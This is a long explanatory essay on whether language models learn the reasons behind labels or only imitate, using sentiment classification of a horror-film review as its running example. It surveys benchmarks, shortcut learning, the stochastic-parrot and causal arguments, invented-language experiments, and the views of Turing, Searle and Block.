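# Can language models learn reasons, or only copy behaviour? Understanding in text classifiers

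## The question, and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text, mostly by predicting missing or upcoming words. These programs now answer questions, write software and sort documents, but people disagree about what they have learned. Critics say they learn to imitate what people write without grasping why people write it. If the critics are right, a model could give the same answers as a person with good reasons without having learned any of those reasons.

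A small task makes the dispute easier to examine. Sentiment classification means labelling a text by the opinion it expresses, usually as positive or negative. Here is a film review of one sentence:

> I expected to hate this horror film, and I was wrong.

The right label is positive, though several of the words ("hate", "horror", "wrong") are common in negative reviews. A program that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would probably mislabel it. Almost any reader of English would label it correctly and could explain that the writer expected to hate the film but didn't. Because the reason is so easy to identify, we can ask fairly precisely whether a model has learned it. On harder tasks, people often can't agree on what the reason is.

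### How a model comes to label a text

A classifier is a system that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Many neural classifiers share the same last step, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, set out for sentiment. The network turns the text into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a matrix with one row per label. This yields one score for each label, say $z_+$ for positive and $z_-$ for negative, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

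$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

Scores of 1 and −1, for instance, give "positive" a probability of about 0.88. The interesting part comes earlier, when the network turns the text into numbers.

That earlier part usually comes from a pretrained language model, a network already trained to predict words. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes how BERT, a widely used model from 2018, was trained. BERT's developers hid 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Wikipedia passages and books, and trained the network to fill them in. Nobody has to label the text. If the fourth word of the horror review is hidden, training adjusts the network to give "hate" a higher probability there. The models behind today's chatbots learn mostly by predicting the next token instead.

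Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on examples of one task or behaviour. For sentiment, developers add the small output layer described above and supply reviews with their labels. For each review, the training procedure computes a loss, typically $-\ln p(\text{correct label})$, and adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce it. A network that gives the horror review a 0.2 probability of being positive has a loss of 1.61, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss depends only on that probability, so a network that reached 0.9 because of "I was wrong" would have the same loss as one that reached it because of "film".

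It is also possible to skip fine-tuning and put the task to a general model in words. The prompts that Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, used contain an instruction, the permitted labels and the text. One can then read off the label that the model writes, or compute how probable the model makes each permitted label. Since a label such as "very positive" takes more than one token, the second method adds up logarithms:

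$$\log p(\text{label}) = \sum_i \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{prompt, earlier tokens})$$

The choice hardly affected accuracy. Across five tasks with three to 151 labels, accuracy averaged 72.4 percent with written labels and 72.3 percent with summed probabilities. Cook and Song note that small fine-tuned models often still beat prompted ones, but that the gap is shrinking. The gap has more or less closed on Nepali sentences with three sentiment labels. The prompted model Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in *NEPSEE* (2026), but it led the fine-tuned model NepBERTa by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be due to chance.

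The question about reasons arises for both kinds of classifier, but in somewhat different ways. A fine-tuned classifier can learn what makes a review positive from thousands of labelled reviews. A prompted model may not have been trained on this specific task, in which case whatever it has learned about praise and blame must come from pretraining and the general training that followed.

### What a benchmark score measures

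*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) defines a benchmark as a quantitative test made of standardised questions, each with a single correct response. In text classification, the questions are texts and the responses are labels. Researchers set aside some of the labelled texts before training as a held-out test set. The model's accuracy is the share of these texts that it labels correctly after training. Memorising the training examples and their labels does not help the model label texts that were not among them.

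The held-out texts normally come from the same source as the training texts, so a high score shows that the classifier can predict the labels of more texts of that sort. Texts from a different source or situation are called out-of-distribution. For a classifier trained on film reviews, these include reviews of kitchen appliances and film reviews written twenty years later. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) lists poor performance on such texts as a persistent weakness of the field, since models trained on old reviews or on reviews from one site often fail on other reviews.

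Two English datasets have served as the standard tests. The larger is usually called IMDb, after the website its texts came from. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, collected 50,000 user reviews from the site, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. Reviews with four stars or fewer out of ten count as negative, those with seven or more count as positive, and the dataset leaves out the rest.

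Maas and colleagues also put different films into the training and test halves, so that a classifier could not do well by linking a character's name to a label. This was possible in an older collection of 2,000 film reviews, where 1,299 shared their film with at least one other review. When researchers split that collection at random in the usual way, about half of the test reviews had a counterpart in the training set with the same film and label. A character's name would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label right. Separating the films removes this shortcut but does not show how many others remain.

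The other dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Socher and colleagues split these by grammatical structure into 215,154 distinct phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order, so that the rest of a sentence would not influence their rating of a phrase. The two-label version drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

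This two-label version became widely known as SST-2 when *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made it one of nine tasks in a benchmark of language understanding. *GLUE* describes the labels as sentence-level but counts 67,000 training items, far more than the treebank has sentences, so the training set must include shorter phrases too. Published SST-2 scores also need some care because GLUE does not release all of its test labels, and some researchers report accuracy on the development sentences instead, as in *EmbBERT* (2025). The development set has 872 sentences, so one percentage point is about nine sentences.

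"The right label" means slightly different things in the two datasets. An IMDb label reflects what the writer thought of the film, based on a star rating that the classifier never sees, while a treebank label reflects how three readers interpreted the words. The two labels would almost certainly agree for the horror review, but they could easily differ on a sarcastic review, or one whose writer complains for a page and then gives eight stars.

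Scores on both datasets are now high. Gosai and colleagues report that accuracy on film-review benchmarks rose from about 82 percent for early word-counting methods to 97 or 98 percent for large language models. The accuracy of prompted models can vary a good deal with the prompt. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model labelled 85 percent of SST-2 items correctly with a basic prompt and 91 percent when the prompt included a few worked examples.

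### Supporting, operative and stated reasons

The word "reason" covers several things that are easily confused. A supporting reason is what makes a label or action right. In the horror review, it is the overturned expectation. Strictly, the sentence reports only that the writer did not hate the film, which is a little short of praise. Socher and colleagues make a similar point about "not terrible", which means less bad than terrible but not necessarily good. Readers still take the review as approval, because people seldom bother to say they were wrong about a film they found merely tolerable.

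An operative reason is whatever in the model or its input caused it to give its output. Suppose a classifier learned from reviews on a horror fans' website, where most reviews of horror films are favourable. It might label the example positive because of the word "horror". The label would be right, but the operative reason would have nothing to do with what makes it right. If "wrong" were changed to "right" in the example, the classifier would presumably still answer "positive".

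A stated reason is the explanation the model gives in words for its output. A chatbot asked why it chose "positive" may well write that the reviewer's low expectations proved mistaken. That is the correct supporting reason, but the explanation is faithful only if it is also the operative reason.

Accuracy compares a model's labels with the dataset's labels, so none of these differences affects it. Storks and Chai (2021), in *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, complain that benchmarks reward systems for predicting correctly without "showing their work", and propose that a classifier should base its answer on the same evidence a person would. They tested for this on a task in which the model judges whether a dialogue implies a given statement. People marked which parts of each dialogue were enough to imply the statement. The researchers then ran the model on every consecutive stretch of the dialogue,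 and counted an answer as coherent only if the model was right about the whole dialogue and every stretch. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model judged 70.9 percent of the dialogues correctly and was coherent on 39.0 percent.

This test is severe because a four-turn dialogue contains ten such stretches, counting the whole, and a mistake on any one of them fails the dialogue. Fragments are also unlike the complete dialogues the model trained on, which may explain part of the drop. But the score was still only 47.5 percent on a more lenient version that averages over the stretches. An equivalent test for the horror review would give a classifier only "I expected to hate this horror film". If the classifier labels that positive too, the second half of the sentence probably wasn't the reason it labelled the full review positive.

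### What "the model learned the reason" can mean

Saying that a model has learned why the horror review is positive might mean that the model responds to the supporting reason, so the overturned expectation changes its output. It could also mean that the model can state the reason when asked, or that it acts on the reason in new situations. In the last case, a model that learned from film reviews would also classify this blender review as positive: "Everyone told me this blender would break within a week, and everyone was mistaken."

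A model can do one of these things without the others. A fine-tuned BERT classifier outputs only two probabilities, so it cannot state a reason even if it responds to the right one. Another classifier might respond to "I was wrong" in film reviews but not to comparable phrases in blender reviews.

In an experiment by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reported in *SOUL*, the more accurate model gave worse justifications. Models had to judge whether statements about a review were true, false or not settled by the text. Flan-T5, a small model fine-tuned on the task, judged 79.3 percent correctly, while the May 2023 version of ChatGPT judged 72.1 percent correctly. The models also had to write justifications. Human raters and GPT-4 looked at a sample of 50 and found ChatGPT's well reasoned, while Flan-T5 often just copied from the review. These models are long out of date, but the gap between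 giving correct answers and giving good reasons does not depend on their age. Philosophers' disagreement about what understanding is comes partly from disagreement about which of these abilities it requires.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the critics' claim is that models of this kind cannot learn reasons. Keller and Eisenmann report a common argument for it, which is that understanding requires causal knowledge, and training that only tracks which words occur together may be unable to supply any. They themselves think it is premature to rule understanding out. The weak form is that the models' scores do not show that they have learned reasons. Deng and colleagues argue that a model can find the overall sentiment label from superficial features, such as the presence of certain positive or negative words, so a good score need not reflect a grasp of the opinion.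 Someone can accept the weak form and still think it quite likely that the models have learned reasons.

The two forms need different evidence. For the weak form, it is enough to find one system that scores well and demonstrably ignores the supporting reason. Maas and colleagues trained such a system when the IMDb dataset first appeared. Their classifier used only which words a review contained, not their order, and it labelled 87.8 percent of the test reviews correctly. It could not have learned how "I was wrong" bears on "I expected to hate", so a score of 88 percent on IMDb is no evidence that a model has learned such things. A score of 97 percent is harder to dismiss, since word counting does not get that far. The extra points might come from supporting reasons or from subtler shortcuts. Finding out which requires edited texts, measurements inside the model, or checks on its explanations,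 rather than another accuracy figure.

Such failures, however many, do not establish the strong form. They show that particular models, trained in particular ways, did not learn a reason, but a later model might. Showing that it is impossible requires an argument about what training on text can and cannot produce. One clear case of a model that learned a reason would refute the strong form, provided both sides agree on what "learn" means. If being able to state the reason were enough, the justifications that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 would nearly settle the question. Critics can answer that people write justifications too, so a model could produce plausible ones by imitating them.

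## The argument that learning from text yields only imitation

In 2022, researchers who work on language processing were almost evenly divided over the strong claim. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey that asked 480 of them whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Fifty-one percent said it could. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun disagreed, writing that same year that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained until the heat death of the universe.

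The claim that learning from text can never produce more than imitation needs an argument about what text can teach. Critics have offered several, and people tend to treat them as one although they have different weaknesses.

### From form to meaning

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. The problem is like trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more symbols. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols have to get their meaning through the senses, from an ability to pick out the things they stand for. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which people understand because they have bodies, while a language model can only connect it to other words.

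Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, applied this thought to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). By form they mean whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page. By meaning they mean the relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. On this definition, meaning is a set of pairs,

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

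where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains intents. To understand an expression is to recover the intent that goes with it. In the horror review, the expression is a string of eleven words and the intent is, roughly, to say that the film is good. Training text contains the expressions without the intents.

They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works for small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt at one turned out. The octopus can send something encouraging, but it has no idea what a coconut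 is. Later a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful reply.

The argument behind the story goes like this:

1. A model trained only on text has access only to form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside the text, such as a speaker's intent or a thing in the world.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

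Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the conclusion its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the costs and risks of ever larger models. They argue that a language model strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and that any sense in the result comes from the reader. Bender has kept to this view. In a recent book, quoted in Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), she and Alex Hanna write that these models "only manipulate the form of language".

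The usual reply is that premise 2 leaves out a large part of meaning. On the conceptual-role view, a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words and concepts. People blind from birth can know a fair amount about colours in this way, for instance that orange is closer to red than to blue. Mitchell and Krakauer quote researchers who think that language models "likely capture important aspects of meaning" for this reason, since a large body of text contains many relations between words.

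Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks. People choose their words because of what they intend and what the world is like, so the words carry information about both. Reviewers who enjoyed a film write differently from reviewers who didn't, and a learner can pick up the difference from the text alone. But text may not give the learner any idea of what enjoying a film is like.

The octopus story has proved a poor forecast of what models would be able to do. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got nonsense. A current chatbot can give A sensible advice, because its training text, unlike the chat on the cable, includes a great deal about bears and sticks. But the argument is also about what meaning is. If meaning is by definition a link to communicative intent, then good advice about bears does not show that the link exists. Lupyan thinks use is what counts,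 and argues this against linguists who fault ChatGPT for failing to draw the grammatical structure of a sentence. Lupyan's five-year-old can't do that either, but is a highly competent speaker.

This disagreement matters less for a text classifier than one might expect. The overturned expectation in the horror review is largely a relation between words on the page, so a system with access only to text could in principle respond to it. Premise 1 is also out of date for many systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "large language model" to include models that process images as well as text. Bender and Koller allow that data of this kind, which contain more than form, could teach a model some meaning.

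### From association to cause

A different argument grants that a model may learn what words mean and denies that it can learn why things happen. It draws on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who sorts questions about causes into three levels. Here they are for a made-up case, in which $X$ is heavy advertising for a film and $Y$ is good reviews:

| Level | Question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
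| Association | Do heavily advertised films get better reviews? | $P(Y \mid X)$ |
| Intervention | If a studio decided to advertise a film heavily, would it get better reviews? | $P(Y \mid do(X))$ |
| Counterfactual | This film had heavy advertising and good reviews. Would the reviews have been good without the advertising? | $P(Y_{X=0} \mid X=1, Y=1)$ |

Data about association do not, in general, settle questions about intervention. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 films were heavily advertised, and 400 of those got good reviews, compared with only 100 of the other 500. Advertising might sway reviewers, in which case about 80 percent of films would get good reviews if studios advertised them all heavily. Or studios might advertise films that are good anyway, and the advertisements might do nothing, in which case the share would stay at 50 percent. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and a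 million more films collected in the same way would not help to choose between them. An experiment would help. The result is qualified with "in general" because data about association can also be enough when combined with a measure of quality and the right extra assumption, for instance that quality is the only thing that affects both advertising and reviews.

Critics can build an argument on this:

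1. Text gives a model only associations, namely between words.
2. Associations alone do not in general fix the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
3. To grasp why something is so, one has to be able to answer questions of those kinds.
4. So a model trained on text cannot grasp why anything is so.

Mitchell and Krakauer have some sympathy with this argument. They describe human understanding as based on compact causal models, such as Newton's account of planetary motion, and contrast these with the enormous stores of correlations in language models. But they leave open whether a large enough model might form something like causal models too.

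Premise 3 seems right, at least for the horror review. Someone who sees why the review is positive also knows that it would be negative if "wrong" became "right". The problem is premise 1. Text is not much like a table of films, because it can contain a sentence such as "We advertised the film in ten cities chosen at random, and its reviews there were no better." A model that learns from this sentence has not done an experiment, but neither has a student who reads it in a textbook. Text also contains explanations, instructions for designing experiments, and arguments about what caused what. The model only observes what people wrote, but much of that is about interventions. Pearl's result limits what anyone can infer from a bare record of events, but a reader can still learn what other people found out by intervening.

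A critic could answer that the model might only learn to repeat the finding about the ten cities, and be unable to work out the effect of anything nobody has written about. That may well be true of some models, but it does not follow from Pearl's result. It is a guess about what a model does with the reports it reads, and one way to check it would be to ask the model about new cases. Many systems now also do more than read. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt what they do next. A model that changes a line of code, runs the program and sees a test fail has carried out a small intervention of its own.

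For classifiers, the argument is stronger against fine-tuning than against pretraining. Labelled reviews rarely come in pairs that differ by a single word. If most of the reviews that mention "horror" are positive, the labels alone may not show whether a positive label depends on that word or on the writer's praise. The much larger body of pretraining text probably fills that gap in some models but not in others.

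### From the training objective

The most popular version of the claim is that a language model just predicts the next word. As an argument, it needs the premises that training rewards the model only for predicting words and that a system does only what its training rewarded. The conclusion is that the model only predicts words, and so does not grasp reasons.

The first premise is true of pretraining, although developers usually train chatbots further, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. The second premise rests on a confusion between a task and a way of doing it. Someone who has to guess the next word after "48 plus 76 is" can get it right either by remembering the answer or by adding the numbers.

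The loss function gives no credit for the method, but it can still favour some methods over others. Suppose that a model has to predict the labels of 1,000 reviews. In 950 of them, counting pleasant and unpleasant words points to the right label, and in 50, including the horror review, it points to the wrong one. A word counter that always gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it favours has an average loss of

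$$0.95 \times (-\ln 0.9) + 0.05 \times (-\ln 0.1) \approx 0.22$$

A model that responded to the supporting reason and gave the right label a probability of 0.9 every time would have a loss of 0.11. More than half of the word counter's loss comes from the 50 awkward reviews, so training favours changes that get them right. But instead of a model that responds to the reason, training might produce one that uses a subtler shortcut, gets most of the 50 right and has almost as low a loss.

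There are examples of both outcomes. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test on which BERT did nearly as well as humans. One item gives the argument that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model must choose which statement fits the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct answer. When they altered the dataset so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

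Neel Nanda and colleagues found the opposite in a small network trained on a kind of addition (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later in the same training run, it began to compute the sums by a general method. The training objective stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain why the network switched from memorising to calculating.

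Models can also acquire abilities that none of their training examples call for. In preliminary, informal tests that Lupyan describes, models that had only been pretrained could write implausible sentences, such as one about a barking cat, but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. They seemed to gain the ability to separate grammar from meaning after fine-tuning on a small set of instructions and answers, none of which involved judging grammar. Nobody seems to know yet why this happens. Still, the results count against the idea that one can list what a model does by listing what its developers rewarded.

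None of this shows that predicting words leads to understanding. Models can learn to predict words through different mechanisms, so neither a low loss nor the fact that a model was trained only to predict words shows whether it understands them.

### Instructions in invented languages

If a language model only reproduces familiar sequences of words, it should do badly when the right answer is a sequence that nobody has written. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this with invented languages. They described the rules of each language in English and gave no examples. A correct answer would make sense to someone who had understood the rules, but would look bizarre to anyone who knew only how English words usually follow each other. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers,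 and found one, in unrelated contexts.

They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning before the answer. None of these models is recent. Llama was a base model, which means it had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The team collected 50 outputs from each set-up for each task.

One set of tasks dealt with an obvious objection, which is that models tend to repeat whatever is in the prompt. The researchers asked for an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences. In a second version, the prompt also listed letter pairs that are rare in English, but still asked for an ordinary English story. In a third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed their prompts, the second and third versions should have produced similar amounts of rare pairs.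 These are the median shares of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output:

| Model | Plain story | Pairs listed, story in English | Pairs used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, no written reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, written reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figure for Qwen with written reasoning is low because the reasoning was in English. Without written reasoning, the share was 62.9 percent. Seeing the pairs made most models use them slightly more, but asking the models to write in them made far more difference. The gap between those two versions was small enough that it could be due to chance only for Llama.

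In a second family of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings. When the instructions said the extra verb should be unrelated to the first, the verbs in each pair became less similar for every model, including Llama. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly, apparently because of the added requirement.

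The hardest tasks were translations from one invented language into another. In one of them, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" stood for past, present and future in the first language, and for future, past and present in the second. A model that copied the endings across would get every tense wrong. This task had about 15 such rules. All the models came closer to the right answers than random strings did, though that is a low bar. A second translation task used mostly digits and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo and Llama 0. Qwen with written reasoning also translated some passages perfectly, which is stronger evidence than a similarity score.

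Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that at least some models form abstractions based on the meaning of an instruction, and that the strong form of the stochastic-parrot claim is therefore false. The exact translations do seem hard to explain by familiar word sequences. The study is less conclusive about what prediction alone can teach, since the base model gave the weakest results and the others had all had further training. Because the researchers judged only outputs, they can say that the models probably used some representation of the rules, but not what it was. Performance also fell steeply once the models could no longer use familiar characters in familiar ways, as one would expect if surface patterns still strongly influenced them.

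They also concede that if patterns may be of any degree of abstraction, "essentially everything discussed in this paper can be described as pattern matching". This makes the parrot claim vaguer. A critic can keep the claim by calling the tense rule a pattern, but then pattern matching includes applying a rule the model has met once, in a language with no speakers. Imitation in that sense is no longer an alternative to learning reasons. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly ask, about very large models, whether it would still make sense to call correlations spurious if a vast system of them did everything that human understanding does.

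### What the proofs of 2026 show about copying

In September 2026, two of the people behind the parrot slogan published *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026). It argued that AI companies had oversold their recent mathematical results, which experts found to be less novel than they had seemed.

The autumn's results are harder to describe that way than the summer's. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any efficient method can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its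 models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models did not copy them from their training text. Anyone who thinks language models can only rearrange passages they have read must now explain how rearranging passages settles questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. The models surely reused known techniques, as mathematicians also do.

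The proofs are weaker evidence about what can be learned from text alone. Developers commonly train models for mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. A model trained this way has learned from feedback on its own attempts as well as from other people's writing.

It is also unclear how far the result carries over to tasks like labelling reviews. A proof consists of supporting reasons, and the checker rejects the whole proof if one step is faulty. A sentiment label comes without reasons, so a correct label counts as correct even if the model chose it because of the word "horror". The same system could therefore produce sound proofs and still label reviews for bad reasons. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the steps may not matter as they do in a proof, which would usually fail if half of them were missing. Quanta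 Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the written reasoning barely affected performance.

### The premise that is still missing

To show that models trained on text cannot learn reasons, critics would need to establish that such training always produces a mechanism that responds to familiar wording and never to the supporting reason. Neither Pearl's levels nor the training objective establishes this, and the invented-language results count against it, at least for models with some training beyond prediction.

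The argument from form to meaning can work without the premise, but it then makes understanding depend on a link to the senses or to a speaker's intent. A text-only model would therefore lack understanding even if it responded to the right reason in every review it read. Some people will accept this consequence. Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), holds that AI does not think or reason as humans do. Her claim could also be true of a model that responded to all the right reasons in some unfamiliar way.

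Applied to the horror review, the missing premise implies that the overturned expectation does not cause a text-trained classifier to answer "positive". Whether that is true could vary between classifiers, so it has to be tested.

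## Philosophical accounts of understanding, and what each asks of a classifier

Even if researchers find out what causes a classifier to call the horror review positive, they still need to know which causes would amount to understanding, or whether causes matter at all. Some philosophers hold that a system understands if it behaves in every respect as if it did. Others think that even perfect behaviour would not prove that a system understands. To see what divides them, imagine a classifier that gives every review the right label, including reviews that nobody has written yet.

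### Turing's examination

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and must work out which is which.

Turing notes that oral exams are already a version of this game, used to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his invented example, the candidate has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests "a spring day" instead, and the candidate objects that it wouldn't scan. The candidate accepts that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubts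 that even a firm sceptic would call a machine that could consistently give such answers "an easy contrivance".

By this standard, perfect labels are weak evidence of understanding. Our classifier cannot defend a label or answer an objection, so an examiner can only test it on more reviews. An examiner could also ask a chatbot that labels reviews to defend its labels and answer objections.

The result also depends on the examiner. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so when people typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it asked about their father. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A sentiment classifier that looks for "hate" and "love" works in much the same way,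 and would seem just as competent to an examiner who tried a few easy reviews.

### Searle's room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people infer that he didn't, and Schank's programs could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

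Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to respond to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, identifying them only by their shapes. People outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they can't tell Searle's answers from a native speaker's. But Searle doesn't understand the story. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show that digital computers could never understand language or think.

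The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would still understand no Chinese, and now "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him". He also considers the suggestion that he would then contain two systems, one for each language, and replies that they would be nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which symbol follows which.

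The memorising step assumes that if a person lacks understanding, so does every part of that person. This kind of inference often fails. For example, a person's heart may weigh 300 grams even though the person does not. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is like weight in this respect. Searle objects that the systems reply assumes what it should prove, since its only ground is that the room gives the right answers. This objection seems fair, but his own claim that the Chinese system knows only shapes also has little independent support.

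Searle could also sort Chinese film reviews into two boxes by following rules, and he could do it without mistakes while not knowing that they were reviews. On his view, then, even a classifier that never errs understands nothing. His verdict would be the same whether the rules told him to look for the symbol for "horror" or to work out whether the writer's expectation was overturned. Since the argument applies to every program, we cannot use it to tell a classifier that responds to the supporting reason from one that uses a shortcut.

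### Block's table

Block also thinks behaviour is not enough, but his reason separates some programs from others. He defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

Block imagines a team that writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side replies sensibly. The number of such conversations is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the team writes what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. Each time an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing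 each one's moves on to the other.

Block accepts that an intelligent system, such as a Martian, might reason quite differently from people. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent. He admits he cannot say exactly what the machine is missing, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with Block's assumption that its replies would be sensible whatever anyone typed.

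A similar table could list every possible review with its label. It would label every review correctly without understanding any of them, but it would be impossible to build. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about $2 \times 10^{47}$ strings of eleven words, the length of the horror review, and about $10^{86}$ strings of twenty words, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most of these are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many for the original BERT to store, since its smaller version has only around 110 million adjustable numbers.

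So a real classifier that did well on a huge range of new reviews could not be a lookup table. It would have to exploit some regularity in the texts, but that regularity could be a shortcut. Block's argument gives us a reason to look at how a classifier arrives at its labels, but it doesn't establish what to look for.

### What would happen if things were different

Philosophers who write about understanding why something is the case have mostly had scientists and students in mind, so their accounts need some adapting to fit a classifier.

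In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens adds a way to find which causes made a difference, which is to start with a full description of the causes and remove whatever isn't needed to produce the result. Both were writing mainly about the causes of events. The words of a review don't cause a label to be right in that sense, but we can ask the same questions about them.

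The horror review is still positive without the word "horror", but it turns negative if "wrong" becomes "right" or "hate" becomes "love". If both words change, the sentence is "I expected to love this horror film, and I was right", which is positive. Someone who understands the original should classify all four versions correctly.

A classifier that only adds up a weight for each word cannot do this, however long it trains. Let $h$, $l$, $w$ and $r$ be its weights for "hate", "love", "wrong" and "right", let $c$ be the total for the rest of the sentence, and let a score above zero mean "positive". It would need

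$$h+w+c>0, \qquad l+r+c>0, \qquad h+r+c<0, \qquad l+w+c<0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $h+l+w+r+2c>0$, and adding the other two gives $h+l+w+r+2c<0$, so no choice of weights satisfies both. To pass, a classifier has to take account of how the two words combine, which a network like BERT can do in principle, but it does not have to explain anything.

This is close to the idea behind the tests that edit texts. But as a test of behaviour it has the weakness Block identified, since the giant table would also pass. Woodward and Strevens can reply that understanding requires grasping how the label depends on the words, and that the table contains only separate answers, but then the test has to examine more than outputs.

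### Being able to work with the reason

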